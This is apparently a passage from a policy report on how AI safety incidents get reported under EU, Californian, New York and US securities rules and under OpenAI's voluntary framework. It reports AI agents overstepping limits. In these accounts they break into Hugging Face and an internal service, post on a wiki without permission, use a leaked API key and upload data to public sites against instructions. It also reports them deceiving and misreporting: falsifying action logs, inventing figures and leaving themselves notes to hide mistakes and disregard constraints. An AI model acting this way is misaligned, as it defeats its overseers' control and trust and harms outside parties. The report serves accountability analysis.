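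Few suppliers are likely to have filed such a report yet, because the EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, gives the new dates as December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, a delay of 16 months, and August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws, a delay of 12 months.

The amendments also changed who receives some reports. When one company makes both a high-risk system and the model inside it, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) generally directs its reports to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, which forwards the relevant information to a national authority. If the AI Office finds that a company it supervises has broken the rules, it must publish its decision, including the company's name and any penalty. A company that hides an incident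 could therefore be named publicly, while one that reports promptly may never be. This gives companies a reason to report, but the public still learns little about incidents.

### The European code's deadlines

The Act's other duty covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Their developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets fixed deadlines. A developer has two days if its model seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Each period starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report.

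The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, and the developer's response. The root-cause analysis can wait, but the developer must record any other information it lacks. The CDC recommends something similar for a first public statement, so Calder could use much of the same text for both. Developers then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

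The code does not require developers to file a separate report on a near miss. The AI Office can still learn of one, because a near miss may oblige the developer to update its assessment of the model's risks.

Companies may worry that a report will count against them. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though the law firm doubts whether this will always hold in practice.

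The Hugging Face break-in shows how much the reporting deadline depends on when the count starts. OpenAI, which has signed the code, connected the break-in to its own models on 20 July 2026, so it had until 25 July to report. It told the public on 21 July. But its agents had already taken control of one of its internal services on 4–5 July. If that was a serious cybersecurity breach, the report was due by about 10 July, the day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Reporting it would have required OpenAI's staff to write down the chain of events while the tests were paused, though this might not have prevented anything, since they had not understood what they were seeing.

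OpenAI could have disputed whether the rules applied. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and one of the models was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. But signatories of the code promise to track incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". The Commission also had little power to settle the matter in July, because it could demand information or access to models only from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

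### What counts in the United States

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of the largest models. It recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law sets the bar for a catastrophe at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
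- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so only the deception clause could cover it. Some of the agents did try to falsify the records of their actions, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception. The developer is the first to judge whether this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and experts would disagree about the answer.

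California exempts these reports from its public records law. Its Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised summaries, but they may be too general to help a worried patient. New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely but allows only 72 hours to report. A developer that works in both states and in Europe will therefore have three deadlines for the same event. OpenAI has tried to address some of these requirements in one document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has a section on identifying critical safety incidents and reporting them externally. CIO Dive reports that the document responds to both California's law and the European code.

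US securities rules require some public disclosures, but they exist to protect investors. Listed companies must describe material risks in their regular filings, and a 2023 rule also requires them to disclose a cybersecurity breach within four business days of deciding that it is material. That rule covers threats to the company's own systems and data. When Calder's agent breaks into Marlow's server, Marlow might have to notify investors under this rule if it were listed, but Calder might not, even if it were listed too.

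None of these rules is mainly about telling the people whose records an agent has changed. In Europe, those people have to rely on data protection law. An organisation that loses, exposes or wrongly alters personal data must normally tell the data protection authority within 72 hours, and must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. If a European hospital had forty false bills, this older law would probably matter more to its patients than any rule written for AI.

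### An agent on a forgotten wiki

None of these rules clearly required OpenAI to tell anyone that its agents had taken over a German programming wiki. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) notes that people had edited the site only about twenty times in the previous decade. The agents had permission to read the web but not to write on it, yet they posted through an old feature of the site.

Article 73 would not have applied, because the agents were not a high-risk system and caused no serious harm. The nearest category in the European code is a cybersecurity breach. The agents got around a restriction that OpenAI had set, but it is hard to call unwanted posts on a little-used wiki a serious breach. The Next Web concluded that the episode fits none of the code's categories cleanly.

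California's deception clause comes closer to applying. The agents shared techniques for getting past the limits of their environment, which looks like an attempt to subvert the developer's controls. It is less clear that they deceived OpenAI, since they posted on a public page. It is also less clear that the posts showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The wiki posed no obvious threat to investors. Data protection law would matter only if the agents had posted or altered somebody's personal data.

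Small changes to the incident would have triggered a report. If the agents had broken into a company's private server and done serious damage there, OpenAI would have had five days to report it under the code. If they had altered dosages on a medical site and a reader had become seriously ill, OpenAI would have had 15 days, or ten if the reader had died. The agents' behaviour could be nearly the same in all these cases. The rules depend mostly on what the agents happened to reach, which makes sense for compensating victims but is a poor way to get early warnings.

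OpenAI sent the European Commission a report about the wiki, so a company can report more than the rules require. But the moderator who was deleting the posts had no clear legal right to an explanation.

### OpenAI's voluntary framework

OpenAI tried to fill this gap on 16 September 2026 with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe how it works. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams then review it and put it on one of three tracks:

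- **Ready for disclosure:** OpenAI aims to publish a report within six business days.
- **Minor investigation:** it aims to publish within 12 business days.
- **Larger investigation:** it takes longer, generally because the case is complex and involves other organisations.

OpenAI may issue an early notice before it has finished investigating. It may also delay details for security or legal reasons, or to give others time to fix a flaw. Employees who think a case should be public but are overruled can take it to senior leaders.

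The company published six reports along with the framework. Constantin (2026), in *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, notes that all six involved unreleased research models or training runs:

- A model added unauthorised instructions to the summaries it writes for itself when a task grows too long to keep in view. Some told it to disregard its constraints. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
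- During its training, GPT-5.6 Sol added instructions to hide mistakes and to invent missing data.
- A model looking for company earnings searched public code for leaked API keys, which work like passwords for software. It found one and used it. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up.
- Models uploaded data and an image to public file-hosting sites, in order to cite the data or search for the image, without asking the user.
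- Agents in separate training runs used an internal software store to exchange requests and answers.
- Agents working together put a workbook on a public hosting site so that others could fetch it, although their instructions were to use only local files.

These reports are useful because they describe behaviour that no law clearly required OpenAI to disclose, and they show how hard such behaviour is to name. Axios called all six "safety incidents" in its headline, while OpenAI called them examples of misalignment. Most had no known effect on anyone outside the company, so a reader who pictured six more break-ins like the one at Hugging Face would have been badly wrong. A model that leaves its future self instructions to cover its tracks sounds like a film plot, so it is more important to say in the same sentence that this happened in training.

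The leaked key is different because it belonged to someone. Its owner needed a private message advising them to cancel it, and a public report weeks or months later does not replace that message.

### Who decides what qualifies?

The obvious objection to the framework is that OpenAI chooses which cases to publish and which track they go on. Employees who disagree can appeal only within the company, to much the same leaders who, according to Reuters, kept quiet about the wiki.

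OpenAI replies that the framework favours openness even when it is unclear how much a case matters, and that the company wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no shared framework with explicit disclosure standards. The Next Web had already qualified a similar claim by pointing to the European code that OpenAI signed, but accepted that the code does not cover misalignment that causes neither a security breach nor measurable harm. Jacob Steinhardt of the research organisation Transluce argued that AI should meet the same standards as other high-risk science.

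The reply is reasonable as far as it goes, since somebody has to publish first and a company that waited for agreed criteria might wait for years. But the third track is weak because it has no target in days for complex cases involving outsiders, such as the wiki and the Hugging Face break-in. The firm deadlines therefore apply to the cases the public is least likely to need to hear about quickly. OpenAI could fix much of this by promising an early notice within a fixed time whenever its models have affected anyone outside the company.

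A target of six business days also can't help with a case that nobody has flagged. OpenAI wrote that it had observed the six cases in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October 2025, eleven months before the reports. Both can be true if OpenAI noticed the behaviour long after it happened.

### Databases and company filings

Outsiders keep their own records of AI incidents. Editors select and describe the events in the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, while the OECD's monitor groups news reports. When Allmendinger and colleagues combined the three in a November 2026 study, 6,129 of the 9,001 incidents came only from the OECD's monitor, so most of the combined record depends on what journalists have found. The wiki could not have appeared in it before Reuters and the independent researchers published their findings.

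Company filings fill few of the gaps. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues could compare with filings, companies disclosed the relevant type of risk both before and after the incident in 845 cases, and at neither time in 950. They added it afterwards in 99 cases and dropped it in seven. Only about 1% of incidents led a company to revise its description of a risk to reflect what had happened.

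Two events from November 2024 show what filings tend to leave out. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. In its filings before and after these events, Google's parent company, Alphabet, disclosed the type of risk behind the chatbot's message but not the type behind the loss of traffic, which may have harmed far more people.

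The finding that companies missed half of the incidents depends on how closely a filing has to match the incident. The share missed fell to 42% when the researchers used seven broad categories of risk instead of 24 narrower ones, and to 26% when they counted any mention of harm from AI. The 845 successes are also less informative than they sound, because almost half of the valid matches rest on a general sentence about the company's AI. A company can warn that its chatbot may cause harm without disclosing that it already has.

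The share of large US companies in the S&P 500 that named AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, but these warnings may not help readers much. After the SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, companies began to disclose cyber risks even if they were not especially exposed, and the warnings became less useful for predicting which companies would suffer a breach. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies should also disclose harm to other people, even if it never costs the company anything. They add that public authorities could make such harm a financial risk by holding companies accountable for it.

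### A channel between governments

Governments may need to warn one another faster than any of these rules allow. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

If an AI agent from an American company broke into servers in China, engineers there would see a skilled attack from the United States and might well assume that the US government had ordered it. A private message within hours could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, and it might be more candid than a public one.

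But American officials can pass on only what they know. A developer may have 15 days to report to California, which can forward the report to the federal government but doesn't have to. Unless developers also tell the federal government directly, the channel could go unused during the days when it would matter most. It also doesn't inform the public, since governments have little reason to publish what they tell each other in confidence.

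### What may a company withhold?

A company may reasonably withhold a detail if publishing it would hurt somebody other than the company. Many details qualify, but not those that would only embarrass the company.

The clearest case for holding something back is detail that would help attackers. Suppose Calder's agent got into Marlow's server through a flaw that thousands of other servers share. If Calder publishes the details on the first day, criminals can use the flaw before anyone repairs it. Security researchers usually tell the software's maker privately and publish later, often after 90 days. Calder can do the same, and in the meantime it can tell the public that the flaw exists, which software has it and when the details will follow.

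The instructions that researchers gave an agent are harder to judge. They might help someone reproduce an attack, but OpenAI's August reports omitted them, which left a notable gap. The company could show the full instructions to an outside investigator and publish a version without the dangerous parts. The investigator should then state whether the cuts changed a reader's understanding of the incident, as METR did after the Hugging Face break-in.

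Personal data needs protection even when the company wants to be open. The 400 customers of Marlow need to know that the agent copied their travel dates, but nobody else needs to know their travel plans. Removing names may not be enough. If a transcript mentions a patient with a rare disease in a small town, the neighbours will know who it is. The company can still publish how many people were affected, what kinds of data the agent took and how it will contact those people.

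An investigation can also justify some silence. After the Hugging Face break-in, 15 states demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence, and The Next Web reported that California's attorney general was investigating. A company in this position should avoid publishing one employee's account before investigators have spoken to the others, because witnesses may adjust their memories to fit it. It must also keep its logs, and the European code requires signatories to keep incident records for at least five years. But "we cannot comment on an investigation" is a bad answer to a customer who asks whether an agent took their data, because the investigators' conclusions won't change whether it did.

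Commercial secrecy is the easiest reason for withholding information to abuse. When developers publish summaries of their risk reports under the European code, they can remove sensitive commercial information. They could fairly leave out how they train a model, but they shouldn't leave out that staff saw warning signs, because disclosing that mainly threatens the company's reputation.

When a company withholds details, it can tell readers what kind, why, and when it will review the decision. Readers can then distinguish what the company withheld from what it doesn't know.

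### Announcing a secret

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide how much to reveal about weaknesses their AI research had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. The discovery could help attackers, so it raised the same question about what to withhold as an AI safety incident would. It was not itself such an incident, because no system had harmed anyone or crossed a boundary.

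OpenAI and Anthropic had told the US government what they had found. *The New York Times* then reported that the National Security Agency had asked them to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). On 5 December, the companies published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), which did not announce a pause. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

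Even this much could help an attacker, because someone who knows a weakness exists has more reason to look for it. But news of the findings was already coming out, and silence would have left people to imagine that their bank accounts were open to anyone. The announcement also gives organisations a reason to check which encryption they use and how quickly they could replace it. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If Goldwasser is right, secrecy gives organisations time to fix a weakness, but they still have to fix it.

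The phrase "no immediate threat" is the weakest part of the companies' statement. It may be accurate, but readers can't check it without the findings, and British officials were sincere but wrong when they called beef safe during the BSE crisis. The companies could make the phrase more credible by letting a few outside cryptographers see the work and say publicly whether they agree. The companies could also explain what would change their assessment and set a date for the next update.

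### How aviation keeps both kinds of record

For fifty years, aviation has handled the conflict between secrecy and accountability by running two systems. One collects confidential reports of mistakes and near misses, and the other investigates accidents in public.

The confidential system grew out of the crash of TWA Flight 514 on 1 December 1974. The plane hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when it was safe to descend. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

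The US Federal Aviation Administration set up a system for reporting such near misses in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them, so NASA, which has no power over their licences, took over the reports in 1976. Its staff remove identifying details, warn whoever can fix the danger, and publish many of the reports in a database. A pilot who files within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation, but the protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

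When an aircraft crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates and usually publishes a preliminary report within about a month and a full one a year or two later. Manufacturers and airlines supply experts, but the board controls what it publishes. It also withholds some evidence. The law forbids it to release cockpit voice recordings, so it publishes a transcript of the relevant parts instead.

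An AI version could work much the same way. The engineer who left the sandbox connected to a hospital's server could send a confidential report to a neutral body, which would warn other developers without naming anyone. If the agent changed real patients' bills, the confidential report would not replace a public investigation. Investigators could publish the relevant parts of the agent's transcript and describe the company's mistakes, but leave out the patients' names and perhaps the engineer's.

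Confidential reporting would be harder to set up for AI than for aviation. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, so a report without names could have come from many of them. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so if a report said that a thousand agents had built a secret message board, readers could identify the company almost at once. The neutral body might have to hold such reports until it had several similar ones, or remove so much detail that other developers learned little.

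The public half needs an investigator that can enter a company's premises without being invited. The AI Office gained some powers of this kind in 2026, including the power to inspect premises, copy records and question staff, but it can use them only for certain systems and only to enforce the AI Act. METR, which came closest to filling the safety board's role after the Hugging Face break-in, had no such powers.
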